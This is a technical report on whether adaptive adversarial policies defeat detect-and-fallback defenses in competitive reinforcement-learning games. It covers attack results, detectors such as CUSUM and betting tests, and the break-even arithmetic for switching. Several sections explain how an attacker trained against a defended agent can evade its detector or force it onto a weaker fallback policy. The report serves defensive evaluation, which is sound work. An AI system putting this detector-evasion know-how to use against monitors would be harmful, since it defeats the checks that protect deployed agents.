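# Whether adaptive adversarial policies defeat detect-and-fallback defenses in competitive games

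## How detect-and-fallback defenses and adaptive attackers work

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, collects rewards, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) to collect more. Such agents have beaten champions at Go and reached professional level in StarCraft II. Many learn by self-play, practicing against copies or older versions of themselves. An agent that beats all of its practice opponents can still have weaknesses that none of them exposed, and someone who can play against it often enough can train an opponent to find them. This opponent is called an adversarial policy. It makes one particular agent, called the victim, fail but often plays badly against others.

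A detect-and-fallback defense tries to protect the victim during the game. The victim plays its main policy, which is its strongest, until a detector raises an alarm, then switches to a more conservative fallback policy. Whether this helps depends a good deal on when the attacker trained. An attacker that trained before the defense existed may trigger the alarm at once, but one that trains against the defended agent can learn to avoid triggering it, or to trigger it when doing so helps the attacker.

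### The game and the frozen victim

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) model the contest as a two-player Markov game in *Adversarial Policies*. Each state of the game contains everything that matters for what comes next. In a contest between simulated robots, the state is the positions and velocities of both bodies. At each step the attacker chooses an action a and the victim chooses an action b. The game then moves from state s to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, b), and each player receives a reward. In a zero-sum game the two rewards always add up to zero, so the victim loses whatever the attacker gains. Each player tries to maximize its total reward over the game, usually with later rewards counting slightly less.

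Learning to play such a game from scratch is awkward, because each player's best policy depends on what the other player does, and the other player is learning too. Most of the awkwardness disappears for the attacker once the victim stops learning. Let π(b | s) be the probability that the frozen victim plays b in state s. From the attacker's side, the game now moves according to

T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b), summing over the victim's actions b.

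The victim's fixed policy is now part of the attacker's environment, and its choices affect the attacker's transitions and rewards just as gravity or friction would. The attacker therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard single-agent problem that reinforcement learning algorithms solve. The attacker does not know the transition function T′ because it cannot look inside the victim's policy, but these algorithms do not require it and can learn from the recorded results of play.

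The assumption that the victim stays frozen has some basis in practice. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, because further training could introduce new faults. The argument also extends to games with more than two players. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proves that if every party but one holds its policies fixed, the way the game evolves depends only on the policies of the party that is still learning.

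An attacker still faces a Markov decision process when the victim adds a detector and a fallback. The defended victim acts on both the current state s and a memory m, which holds the detector's running score and a record of which policy is in control. The rule that updates m is fixed, as the policies are, so the decision process now runs over pairs (s, m), and the attacker can learn about the alarm through play. The attacker normally cannot see m, which makes learning harder but need not prevent it. In three of the four games that Gleave and colleagues used, the victims were recurrent neural networks, which also have a hidden memory. In one of those three, a penalty shootout, the attackers still did better than ordinary opponents against the typical victim. The attacker no longer faces a fixed decision process if the defender keeps changing the agent between games, for instance by retuning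 the detector, and then has to train against an opponent that keeps changing.

### The original attack and where attacks stand now

The four games run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. The other two games are sumo wrestling, one with humanoid bodies and one with four-legged "ants". Gleave and colleagues took their victim agents from earlier work, which had trained them in pairs by self-play for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps.

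The attacker had black-box access. It could play against the victim without limit and see the resulting actions, but not the network's weights or activations. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, under 3% as many as the victims, using a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimization. It received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. A training run took about eight hours on four processor cores, so almost anyone could have carried out the attack.

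In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker won 86% of its games, while a normal blocker trained by self-play won 47% against the same runner. The adversarial blocker dropped to the ground and lay in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact. Strange behavior alone does not explain this, because opponents that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of games against the same runner. The attack works through what the runner sees. A runner that could not see its opponent's position almost always beat the adversarial blocker.

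Results in the other games were more uneven. A sumo wrestler loses as soon as it falls, so lying down was no use, and the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The attacker won 62% and 45% of games against the other two humanoid wrestlers, less than ordinary opponents did, and it did poorly with ant bodies. Gleave and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the attacker controls more of the victim's input in the humanoid games, where the opponent's joints take up 24 numbers in the observation, compared with 15 in the ant games. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment can't confirm it because the whole body changes along with the count.

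The weakness extends beyond simulated robots. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes how adversarial policies won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a leading Go program, although amateur human players easily beat the same policies.

More recent attacks mostly give the attacker a better reward to learn from. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, have a language model write four candidate reward functions per round. They train an attacker briefly on each, feed the results back to the language model, and repeat for four rounds. The attacker then trains on the best reward, with a bonus for influencing the victim at moments when a mistake would hurt the victim most. The attack succeeded in 85% of games in You Shall Not Pass, 91% in Kick and Defend and 65% in humanoid sumo, compared with 51%, 68% and 37% for their rerun of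 the 2019 method. Gleave and colleagues had reported 86% for that method in You Shall Not Pass, far above the rerun's 51%, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is real. Jiang and colleagues also let their attacker see the victim's observations, which the 2019 setup did not.

Peng and colleagues used attackers that were not the victim's opponent. They placed neutral units, which take no part in the fight, on StarCraft II maps and trained them to disrupt one side. On four maps, the victims' win rates fell from 95–100% to 0–10%. A detector that monitors only the declared opponent would miss this attack. This report, however, covers two-player games, where the attacker can affect the victim only through the opponent's own body or pieces.

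### Three parts and two ways to fail

A detect-and-fallback agent consists of a detector, a switching rule and a fallback policy. At every step, the detector updates a score from the victim's observations or network activations and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. The switching rule determines which policy chooses the victim's actions after an alarm, and for how long. The victim might use the fallback until the game ends, or return to the main policy after a period without alarms.

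The 2019 results give two reasons to try a detect-and-fallback defense. The adversarial blocker produced unusual activations in the runner's network, which a detector could look for. A runner that could not see its opponent also succeeded, which suggests that there is a fallback policy the attack does not affect.

Detection has to work during play. Guo and Huang's *PolicyGuard* (2026) presents a detector for a related threat, the backdoored agent, which plays normally until a hidden trigger makes it lose on purpose. The paper notes that an earlier detector needed a complete game to pick out the suspicious steps, which is too late to respond. The new detector scores each step as it happens, by how uncertain a statistical model of normal play is about it. Where an opponent's movements served as the trigger, it reached an average score of 0.859, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect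 separation of triggered steps from normal ones. That figure measures only detection, and how much the victim gains from an alarm depends on what it does next. There seems to be no published experiment that trains an attacker against a complete detect-and-switch agent in a competitive game, although one could easily have gone unnoticed. Most of what follows therefore rests on experiments with the separate parts and on reasoning about how they would work together.

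Such an agent can fail because its detector raises no alarm or raises it too late. The detection delay is the number of steps between the start of an attack and the alarm. In a game like You Shall Not Pass, even a short delay may be too long, because changing policy does little for a runner that has already fallen.

The defense can also fail when the detector works. A conservative fallback policy gives up some performance, for example by moving more slowly or ignoring information that would help against an honest opponent. If a competent blocker beats the cautious runner more often than it beats the normal one, an attacker has a reason to trigger the alarm on purpose and then play well. This is a forced fallback. Unlike a false alarm, which comes from an opponent who is not attacking, it does not count as an error in the usual measures of a detector, because the detector correctly flagged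 an attacker.

A more sensitive detector misses fewer attacks but makes it easier for an attacker to force the fallback.

### Fixed and adaptive attackers

A fixed attacker is trained without the defense in place, while an adaptive attacker trains against the complete defended agent, including its detector and fallback. Researchers on language model security make the same distinction, though they vary in what they allow the attacker. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which concerns programs that browse the web for a user, the non-adaptive attacker does not know the defense and uses one default pop-up and landing page for each attack. The adaptive attacker knows how the defense works, including its inputs and decision rules, but not the model's weights, and may query the defended agent for up to ten rounds.

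An attacker in a game will often know less than that but practice far more. It doesn't need to know that a detector exists. If certain movements cause the victim to change its play, and the attacker loses more games as a result, training will steer the attacker away from those movements. Knowing the detector's threshold would speed this up, but the attacker can learn from its wins and losses alone.

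*TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of defenses for language models that look up documents, takes its definition of an adaptive attacker from Carlini and colleagues, and adds that testing a defense only against attacks that predate it establishes nothing. That is slightly too strong, because losing to a fixed attacker shows that a defense does not work, and this test is easy to run first. But passing it is only weak evidence that the defense works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) draws the same conclusion from attacks on language-model defenses, and warns against calling a defense robust based only on static benchmarks.

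There are two reasons to distrust a detect-and-fallback defense that has only been tested against a fixed attacker. First, the 2019 blocker was rewarded only for winning. It wasn't penalized for lying in a heap on the ground, so it had no reason to learn a less conspicuous way to win, and its behavior is little evidence of whether one exists. Second, it trained only against the main policy, so when the victim switches to the fallback, the blocker will probably do badly simply because it has never played that opponent. Testing against a fixed attacker can therefore overstate how well both the detector and the fallback work.

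Peng and colleagues found that a defended victim's win rate can vary widely between attacks, though the defense they tested has no detector. They evaluated PATROL, which uses game theory to retrain the victim, on a small StarCraft II map. The defended victim won 98% of its games with no attack, 82% under their first attack, and 38% after they retrained the attackers. They also changed the number of attacking units between the two attacks, so the drop can't be attributed to adaptation alone.

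### Exploitability and retraining

An adaptive attacker provides an estimate of a policy's exploitability, a concept from game theory. Exploitability is how much a policy loses to its worst-case opponent, relative to the value of the game, which is the result when both sides play perfectly. The worst-case opponent plays a best response, the policy that earns the most against the policy being tested. *DiffFP* (2025) instead describes exploitability as how much an agent could improve its own return by switching to a best response.

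Rock-paper-scissors shows both extremes of exploitability. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who has noticed, and *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) notes that deterministic play is maximally exploitable in this game. A player who picks each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent, so this policy has zero exploitability. It is the equilibrium policy, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, by the minimax theorem, it is also the best choice against an opponent who will find the best response to any policy.

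In larger games, nobody can compute the best response exactly, so researchers train an agent to approximate it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) estimates the exploitability of Solly, an agent that plays Liar's Poker, by freezing copies of it and training a new agent to beat them, which is the same method as the 2019 attack. Because training may stop short of the true best response, the result is only a lower bound on exploitability. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1, the runner in You Shall Not Pass averaged about 0.06 against the normal blocker and −0.72 against the adversarial one (calculated from the two win rates). The runner can therefore guarantee itself no more than −0.72, and a better attacker might push the figure lower. Likewise, when an attacker fails to beat a defended agent, the defense may be sound or the attacker may have trained badly.

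The main alternative to a detector is adversarial retraining, which means training the victim further against adversarial policies. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists detection and adversarial training as separate families of defense. Retraining is meant to remove the weakness from the policy, while a detector leaves it in place and is meant to flag attempts to exploit it. Gleave and colleagues protected a victim against one attacker this way, but a newly trained attacker beat the retrained victim. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that retraining KataGo left its best-known weakness open to new attacks. Retraining can also damage normal play. When Peng and colleagues retrained StarCraft II victims against fixed attackers, the victims' win rate under attack rose from 0% to 80%, but their win rate without an attacker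 fell from 95% to 35%.

In principle, a detector avoids that last drawback, because the main policy is unchanged and the victim gives something up only after an alarm. Whether this advantage holds against an attacker trained against the detector depends on three questions. Can the attacker win while playing normally enough to avoid detection? Can it gain by triggering the alarm and pushing the victim onto a weaker policy? And would the same effort put into adversarial retraining, also tested against attackers that adapt to it, leave the victim less exploitable?

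## Specify the defense and work out when switching pays

The tester has to fix every part of the defended agent before training an attacker against it. If the tester changes the detector's threshold during training, the attacker will have trained partly against a different agent. If the tester sets the threshold after seeing the attack, the result will overstate the strength of the defense. Once the agent is fixed, simple arithmetic shows whether switching to the fallback would help even against an attacker that doesn't adapt.

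### What to write down before testing

The specification should state the detector's input, which can be the victim's observations, the activations inside the victim's network, or the victim's running estimate of how well the game is going. In You Shall Not Pass, the estimate probably comes too late, because it may hardly move until the runner starts to fall. The specification should also name the opponents whose play counted as normal when the developers fitted the detector.

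The threshold fixes a false-alarm rate, and it matters whether that rate is per step or per game. Suppose the detector raises a false alarm on one step in a thousand and a game lasts 500 steps. If the steps were independent, 39% of games against normal opponents would contain at least one false alarm. Limiting false alarms to 3% of games would require a per-step rate of about one in 16,000. In practice, scores on neighboring steps tend to be similar, so false alarms cluster and the 39% is too high, but the per-step and per-game rates still differ greatly.

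After an alarm, the victim can use the fallback for one step, for the rest of the game, or for the rest of a match of several games against the same opponent. Switching one step at a time gives up the least performance, but it mixes two policies that never trained together, and a runner that changes policy mid-stride may fall even if the attacker does nothing. If the victim's policies are recurrent, the fallback network has to process every observation in the background, or its memory will contain nothing about the game when it takes over.

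The defense also needs a rule for switching back to the main policy, which is easy to forget. If the detector scores the main policy's activations, the main network has to keep running after the switch to produce those scores. Even then, the fallback steers the game into positions that may be missing from the detector's fitting data, and these can look abnormal whatever the opponent does. A simple fix is to return to the main policy at the start of the next game.

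Anything the victim remembers between games also changes the attacker's problem. If an alarm in one game affects the next, the attacker has to train on whole matches, because a trick that wins the first game of a twenty-game match may cause the attacker to lose the other nineteen.

The last thing to specify is the fallback, including how the developers made it and how often it beats both normal opponents and known attackers. In a complete specification for You Shall Not Pass, for example, the detector might score the main policy's activations at every step and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold, set so that 3% of games against normal blockers trigger an alarm. After an alarm, the runner would ignore its opponent's position until the game ends, and the next game would start with the main policy.

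### The break-even share of attackers

Let p be the share of the victim's games that are against an attacker. Let d be the share of those games in which the victim switches, and f the share of games against normal opponents in which it switches. The main policy wins a share A of its games against the attacker and N of its games against normal opponents. Switching raises the first figure by G, the fallback's gain against the attacker, and lowers the second by L, the fallback's loss against normal opponents. The defended victim's overall win rate is

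p · (A + d·G) + (1 − p) · (N − f·L).

Without the defense it is p·A + (1 − p)·N. Subtracting one from the other leaves p·d·G − (1 − p)·f·L, so the defense helps when

p·d·G > (1 − p)·f·L.

The two sides are equal when p = f·L / (d·G + f·L), which is the break-even share of attackers.

We can get numbers for G and L from the runner that cannot see its opponent. To find out how the attack works, Gleave and colleagues replaced the part of the runner's observation that describes the opponent with fixed values from a typical starting position, and changed nothing else. Against the adversarial blocker, this masked runner won 99% of its games and the normal runner won 14%, so G is 0.85. Against a normal blocker, the masked runner won 22% and the normal runner won 53%, so L is 0.31.

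With a detector that catches every attacker (d = 1) and raises a false alarm in 3% of games, the break-even share is 0.0093 / 0.8593, or about 1.1%. The table gives the same calculation for other detectors.

| Attackers detected (d) | False alarms in 1% of games | In 3% | In 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 9.9% | 26.7% |

The detection rate d and the false alarm rate f affect the break-even point only through the ratio f/d, so halving d raises it as much as doubling f. In the bottom right corner, d equals f, so the detector is no better than switching at random. Even then, the defense helps on average if more than 27% of opponents are attackers.

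If no attacker ever turns up, a 3% false-alarm rate lowers the runner's win rate by 0.9 percentage points. If one opponent in twenty is an attacker and the detector catches them all, the win rate rises by 3.4 points. Switching raises the win rate whenever the probability that an opponent is attacking, given an alarm, exceeds L / (G + L), which is again 27%. Switching can therefore help even when most alarms are false, up to a break-even point of nearly three in four.

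Any test of this defense should include a permanently masked runner as a baseline. That runner needs no detector and beats the normal runner once attackers make up more than 27% of opponents. A runner that switches using a detector that catches half the attackers, with 3% false alarms, beats both only when attackers make up between about 2% and 41% of opponents. Above that range, the permanently masked runner does better.

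### How far to trust the example

These figures favor the defense in one respect, because the runner was masked from the first step, whereas a real switch comes after some detection delay. If half the alarms came after the runner had lost its balance beyond recovery, G would halve and the break-even share would roughly double, to 2.1%. The 22% win rate works against the defense, because it comes from a network that learned to run while watching its opponent and then lost that information. A runner trained blind from the start would probably do better against normal blockers, so false alarms would lose fewer games.

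How long a switch lasts can matter more than either. Suppose the runner plays matches of 20 games, checks for an attack in each game, and after an alarm wears the mask from the next game to the end of the match. With an independent 3% chance of a false alarm in each game, it would wear the mask in 24% of its games against normal opponents. Against attackers, even with perfect detection, it would wear the mask in only 95% of games, because it always plays the first game without it. Replacing f and d with these shares raises the break-even share from 1.1% to about 8.4%. Resetting the victim after each game loses much less performance, provided the alarm comes early enough in the game to help.

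The 99% is the least reliable number, because it comes from a blocker that had never trained against the masked runner. An adaptive attacker could lower both d and G, and if G fell below zero, switching would not be worthwhile at any share of attackers. That share, p, is not fixed either, because people attack more often where attacks work. A defense should therefore pass the break-even test before anyone trains an adaptive attacker against it.

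### Systems that switch policies under attack

Researchers have built several agents that change policy when attacked. In these experiments, the attacker falsifies the agent's observations, usually within a small limit, but does not act as an opponent or change the real situation.

Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018), in *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries*, gave their agent one policy for normal conditions, one for attacks, and a master policy that chooses between them. The detection signal is the advantage, which is how much better or worse things turned out than the agent expected. The master policy receives the advantage for each of the other two policies and decides, at every step or at set intervals, whether to switch. All three policies keep learning during use.

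In the main comparison, an oracle replaced the master and told the agent when it was under attack. Scores were scaled so that an agent that never met an attack gets 1 in testing. When attacks and calm alternated in long stretches, the two-policy agent scored 0.55 during training and an ordinary agent scored 0.24. In test runs without attacks, they scored 0.99 and 0.47. These test scores measure how well the separate policy kept attacks from spoiling normal play, not how well the agents played under attack. On a pole-balancing task, the trained master learned to use different policies during attacks and calm, with few exceptions.

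The attacks were mostly random noise or a constant shift, switched on and off on a schedule, so the attacker did not adapt. Havens and colleagues argue, but did not test, that even a clever attacker would struggle because it would have to show the agent situations in which the agent expected rewards as bad as those it was getting. They also acknowledge that the agent can't notice an attack until it gets an unexpectedly bad result. That may be tolerable when balancing a pole for thousands of steps, but it is much less so in a short game decided by one fall.

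A slower defense uses no alarms. In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) train five policies, each chosen to do well against some attack that the others handle badly. At the start of each episode, the victim draws one policy at random, with weights that depend on past rewards. The weights follow EXP3, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options when an adversary may control the rewards. After each episode, EXP3 credits the policy just used with the total reward divided by the probability of having drawn that policy, so that rarely used policies are not undervalued.

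On Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, this agent earned 4,312 points under the strongest attack, compared with 3,164 for the best earlier defense. Without an attack, it earned 5,769, compared with 5,596. Most of the gain seems to come from the quality of the policies in the set rather than from switching between them. When Liu and colleagues applied the same selection rule to three older robust policies, the reward under the strongest attack was 3,246, barely above the best of the three alone. This is a reason to spend more effort on the fallback than on the switching rule.

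The rule is also slow, taking up to 800 episodes to settle on the best policy against a fixed attacker. The proof limits its average shortfall from the best single policy in the set to 2H·√(K·log K / T) after T episodes, where K is the number of policies and H is the largest possible reward. With five policies, the shortfall is guaranteed to be below a tenth of H only after about 3,200 episodes. Few opponents other than an attacker in training play that many games.

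Of the three, Liu and colleagues come closest to an adaptive attacker. They describe how to train one that knows all the victim's policies and looks for the attack that leaves the victim worst off even after the victim has found its best mixture of them. That attack then stays fixed while the victim adjusts. In their experiments with changing attacks, the attacker only turned a fixed attack on and off, at regular intervals or at random. An attacker that timed its changes to the victim's mixture weights would be a harder test.

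In the most recent of these systems, described in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025), a simulated drone chooses among an ordinary policy and four robust ones while avoiding moving obstacles. The signal is the distance between the distributions of the drone's value estimates under correct and falsified observations, and a policy with a smaller distance counts as safer. The switching rule, discounted Thompson sampling, maintains a probability distribution over each policy's chance of success, draws a random value from each distribution, and uses the policy with the highest draw. It gradually gives older results less weight so that it can follow a changing attack.

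Panda and Guo report average rewards about 50% higher under attack, with roughly 5% more conflict-free flights than one earlier robust method and 10% more than another. Neither attack they tested was trained against the switching rule. One used gradients to falsify the drone's observations, and the other added a small random error to its reported position. Their theory is meant to show that rewards keep improving under unfamiliar attacks, but it doesn't make up for that missing test. It assumes that an attack changes slowly or stays constant for long stretches, and one step of the proof differentiates both sides of an inequality, which is not valid in general.

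This signal would be hard to use in a game. Computing it requires a correct observation to compare with the false one, and when the adversarial blocker lies on the ground, the runner's observation of it is correct. In a game, only the rules, the physics and the attacker's own need to win also limit how far it can move the victim's observations.

### Switching agents built for games

Game theorists have worked on switching for longer, mostly to exploit weak opponents. Several methods in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) assume the opponent switches among a few fixed strategies. DriftER learns a model that predicts the opponent's actions and treats a rise in prediction errors as a sign that the strategy has changed. BPR+ uses a drop in its own results as the sign and stores what it has learned in case the old strategy returns. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*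 (2021) describes a neural-network version that uses both the opponent's behavior and the reward.

These detectors would be natural candidates for a defended victim, but they need the opponent to keep the same policy for a while. DriftER, for example, has to learn its model during such a period. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024), which instead tracks a running estimate of prediction error, points out that frequent switching makes an opponent look random to the older methods. An attacker that benefited from looking random would learn to switch often.

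Conitzer and Sandholm's *AWESOME* presents the algorithm most similar to detect-and-fallback, designed for games that the same players repeat many times. The agent adapts to its opponents while they appear to be playing fixed strategies and otherwise falls back to an equilibrium strategy computed in advance. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the agent learns the best response to opponents that eventually settle on fixed strategies, and that copies of it playing each other reach an equilibrium. Neither guarantee limits how much an opponent can win by appearing to play a fixed strategy and then changing it.

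*Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) tested the algorithm and found that it nearly always converged, but most often to an equilibrium when another equilibrium was better for at least one player and worse for neither. The fallback was the likely cause, since the implementation used the first equilibrium a standard solver found. This problem cannot arise in a two-player zero-sum game, because every equilibrium has the same value.

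In work on safe exploitation, the agent starts from an equilibrium strategy and departs from it only to exploit an opponent's mistakes, with a limit on how much it can lose by doing so. A victim built this way would instead start with its fallback and switch to the main policy once the opponent seemed normal. If the fallback is the masked runner, playing the first of every 20 games masked would lower the average win rate against normal blockers by about 1.6 percentage points. An attacker could also play the first game normally and attack in the second.

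*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) analyzes the risk of acting on a doubtful belief in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins a point if two coins match and loses a point if they don't. Suppose the player has a belief about which side the opponent will show, acts on it with probability λ, and otherwise flips a coin. If the belief is right, the player wins λ on average, which is 1 − λ less than full trust would have earned. If it is wrong, the player loses λ on average, which is 1 + λ worse than the best reply. No strategy makes both shortfalls smaller. A detector's alarm can also be wrong, so switching only some of the time reduces the loss from a false alarm but weakens protection against a real attack.

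A limit on losses is most useful if the designer checks it before the agent plays. The method in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) builds a cautious model of the opponent from the evidence so far and computes a response to it. Before the agent uses that response, the method measures how much it would lose to a best response in the original game. For robots like the runner, the designer can only estimate this loss, by training attackers against the complete agent.

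## Test the detector against attackers that ignore it

The first test of a fully specified defense runs the detector against fixed attackers. If the detector misses these, it is unlikely to catch an attacker trained to evade it, so the tester can skip training one. The results also provide a baseline for judging adaptive attackers. If an adaptive attacker goes undetected in 70% of its games, adaptation explains most of that when fixed attackers went undetected in 5% of theirs, but almost none of it when they went undetected in 65%. Passing this test proves little by itself, because fixed attackers are not trained to avoid detection.

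During the test, the victim keeps its main policy for the whole game while the tester records the detector's score at every step. The first alarm depends only on the steps before it, so the tester can use one set of recordings to find when any threshold would have triggered it. Testing several attackers per victim is worthwhile. Gleave and colleagues trained five from different random seeds and kept the best, but a weaker attacker may win in a way that looks more ordinary.

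### How unusual an attack looks inside the victim

The runner's two hidden layers have 64 units each, so its activations at each step are 128 numbers. Gleave and colleagues recorded 20,000 steps of each victim's activations against each opponent. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture to the activations from games against one normal opponent. This model describes the data as a blend of 20 bell-shaped clouds and assigns any new point a likelihood, which is high near the clouds and low far from them.

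The adversarial policies produced the least likely activations. An opponent that moved at random produced activations nearly as unlikely, although it almost never won in sumo or You Shall Not Pass. Unlikely activations therefore don't by themselves show that an opponent is dangerous. An alarm against a random opponent probably does little harm, since the fallback should beat it too.

False alarms against competent opponents matter more. In most of the games, normal opponents that weren't used to fit the mixture had almost as high an average likelihood as held-out steps against the opponent that was. In humanoid sumo, their likelihood was as low as the random policy's. A threshold strict enough to catch the adversarial wrestler there would probably also flag unfamiliar normal wrestlers. The comparison reports only average likelihoods, so it doesn't show how many individual steps a detector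 with a threshold would misclassify.

The attack is strongest in You Shall Not Pass, but the collection of trained agents that Gleave and colleagues used has only one runner and one blocker for that game. A tester who wants to know how a detector treats unfamiliar blockers has to train some first.

### Adding up weak evidence with CUSUM

A single step rarely gives enough evidence for an alarm. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from the 1950s that adds up small signs until they amount to something. The tester first puts the detector's score on a standard scale by subtracting its average in normal play and dividing by its standard deviation, with higher values meaning more abnormal. Let x be the score at the current step and S the running sum, which starts at zero. At each step,

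S ← max(0, S + x − k),

and the detector raises an alarm when S exceeds h. The allowance k is the amount of abnormality that the detector forgives at each step. The limit h sets how much unforgiven abnormality it takes to cause an alarm.

Here is an invented run with k = 0.5 and h = 4, in which the attack begins at step 5.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
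| Score x | 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Sum S | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

The alarm comes at step 9, a detection delay of four steps. A per-step threshold of 2.5 would have missed this attack, because no score gets that high.

If the score averages m during an attack, the delay is roughly h / (m − k) steps. With the settings above, an average of 1.5 triggers an alarm in about four steps and an average of 0.7 in about twenty. Below 0.5 the sum has no upward trend, so only a chance run of high scores triggers an alarm, and an adaptive attacker can exploit this. Lowering k lets the detector catch some of these attacks, but then variation in normal play starts to add up as well.

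CUSUM works with any score. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) uses it to find a compromised member of a cooperating team. Each agent trains a network to predict a teammate's next action as a bell-shaped distribution whose center and spread depend on the situation. The score is the log-likelihood of the action the teammate took minus the log-likelihood of the most likely action. If the predictions are right and an action has d dimensions, this score has a mean of −d/2 and a variance of d/2 in every situation, so one allowance and one limit serve for the whole game even though the expected behavior keeps changing.

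A humanoid in the MuJoCo games has 17 action dimensions, so a well-predicted blocker would average −8.5 with a standard deviation of 2.9. If each command were off by one predicted standard deviation, the average would drop to −17, and a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4 would detect the change in about two steps (calculated from the formulas above). Kazari and colleagues run a second sum in the other direction, which rises when a teammate's actions are suspiciously close to the prediction.

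Against the most damaging attacks, the detector scored above 0.95 (random guessing scores 0.5) in all four environments, where episodes lasted 25 to 200 steps. The result may not carry over to competitive games. Teammates train together, so the predictor learns the habits of the agent it will watch, whereas an opponent may be unfamiliar. A runner in You Shall Not Pass would also have to infer the blocker's commands from its movements, because the runner sees only the positions of the blocker's joints.

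### Betting against normal play

A CUSUM left running on normal play will sooner or later raise a false alarm, so its limit has to suit the length of the game. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a test whose false-alarm rate stays under a chosen level however long the play continues. It needs two policies for the watched player, a normal one and a suspected alternative, and resembles a gambler betting on the alternative:

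1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. After each action, multiply the stake by the probability of that action under the alternative, divided by its probability under the normal policy.
3. Raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20.

If the player follows the normal policy, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the gambler can't expect to get richer. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 times the starting amount is then at most one in twenty.

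Gauthier and colleagues tried the test on a small soccer game on a 5-by-4 grid. One player carries the ball toward a goal column and the other defends, but the defender's moves fail a quarter of the time. The normal policy is the game's equilibrium, adjusted so that every action has at least a 1% chance. The alternative policy is a timid ball carrier that cuts its probability of moving toward the goal by 90% and shifts that probability to retreating or waiting. The watched player mixes the timid policy into equilibrium play with a weight ε of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.5.

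In an open position, the equilibrium ball carrier advances with probability 0.96 and retreats or waits with probability 0.01 each. At ε = 0.2, each advance multiplies the stake by 0.82 and each retreat or wait multiplies it by 9.6, so two retreats in a row would raise the alarm.

Gauthier and colleagues plotted the average detection time over 150 runs at each ε but did not list the values. The table below gives estimates for open positions, calculated from the action probabilities. The lower figure is the logarithm of 20 divided by the average increase in the stake's logarithm per step, and the higher one allows for the stake overshooting 20 on its last step.

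| Size of deviation (ε) | Expected steps to an alarm (calculated) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98–136 |
| 0.1 | 31–49 |
| 0.2 | 11–19 |
| 0.3 | 6–11 |
| 0.5 | 3–6 |

In theory, detection time should grow as 1/ε² for small deviations, so halving the deviation should quadruple the time. Gauthier and colleagues report that their measured times followed this pattern. The calculated times grow more slowly because, in an open position, even the smallest of these deviations triples the chance of a retreat, which is too large a change for a small-deviation formula. The measured times cover every position in the game, so they need not match the calculated times.

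Either way, the delays are long for such a short game. In a sample episode of equilibrium play, the ball carrier scored after five moves. Detecting a deviation of 0.1 would take at least six games of that length, with the stake carried over from one game to the next.

The test also assumes that the deviation starts when the monitoring does. While the player behaves normally, the stake shrinks, by about 40% per step at ε = 0.5. If the ball carrier played 20 normal steps in open positions before turning timid, the alarm would come about 12 steps after the change instead of 3. CUSUM doesn't have this problem, because its sum can't fall below zero. A tester can combine the methods by feeding the logarithm of each multiplier into a CUSUM, but then loses the guarantee about false alarms.

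### Why a departure from equilibrium is not an attack

The soccer test catches a player that is mostly hurting itself. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can't gain by leaving the equilibrium while the other player stays there. If the victim really played an equilibrium, no deviation could hurt it, and switching to a weaker fallback against a timid opponent would only give back some of the wins that opponent was conceding.

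In a second experiment, three predators hunted one prey on a 10 by 10 grid. The normal policy for the suspect predator was a random walk, and the deviation was to chase the prey. The strength of the deviation was not specified in advance, so the monitor averaged its bets over five possible values. In a sample run, it raised an alarm within nine steps, even though the suspect was only hunting sensibly.

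The version of the test for simple repeated games is worse at finding the players who cause a disturbance. It doesn't need to know the normal policy. For each player and each possible action, it keeps a stake that grows when that action would have earned more than the one the player chose. Gauthier and colleagues ran it on a population of 20 playing rock-paper-scissors, where 15 played all three moves equally and 5 favored rock. It raised alarms mainly for the 15, because they could have profited by playing paper more often. That is correct for a test of equilibrium, but the 5 who favored rock caused the disturbance.

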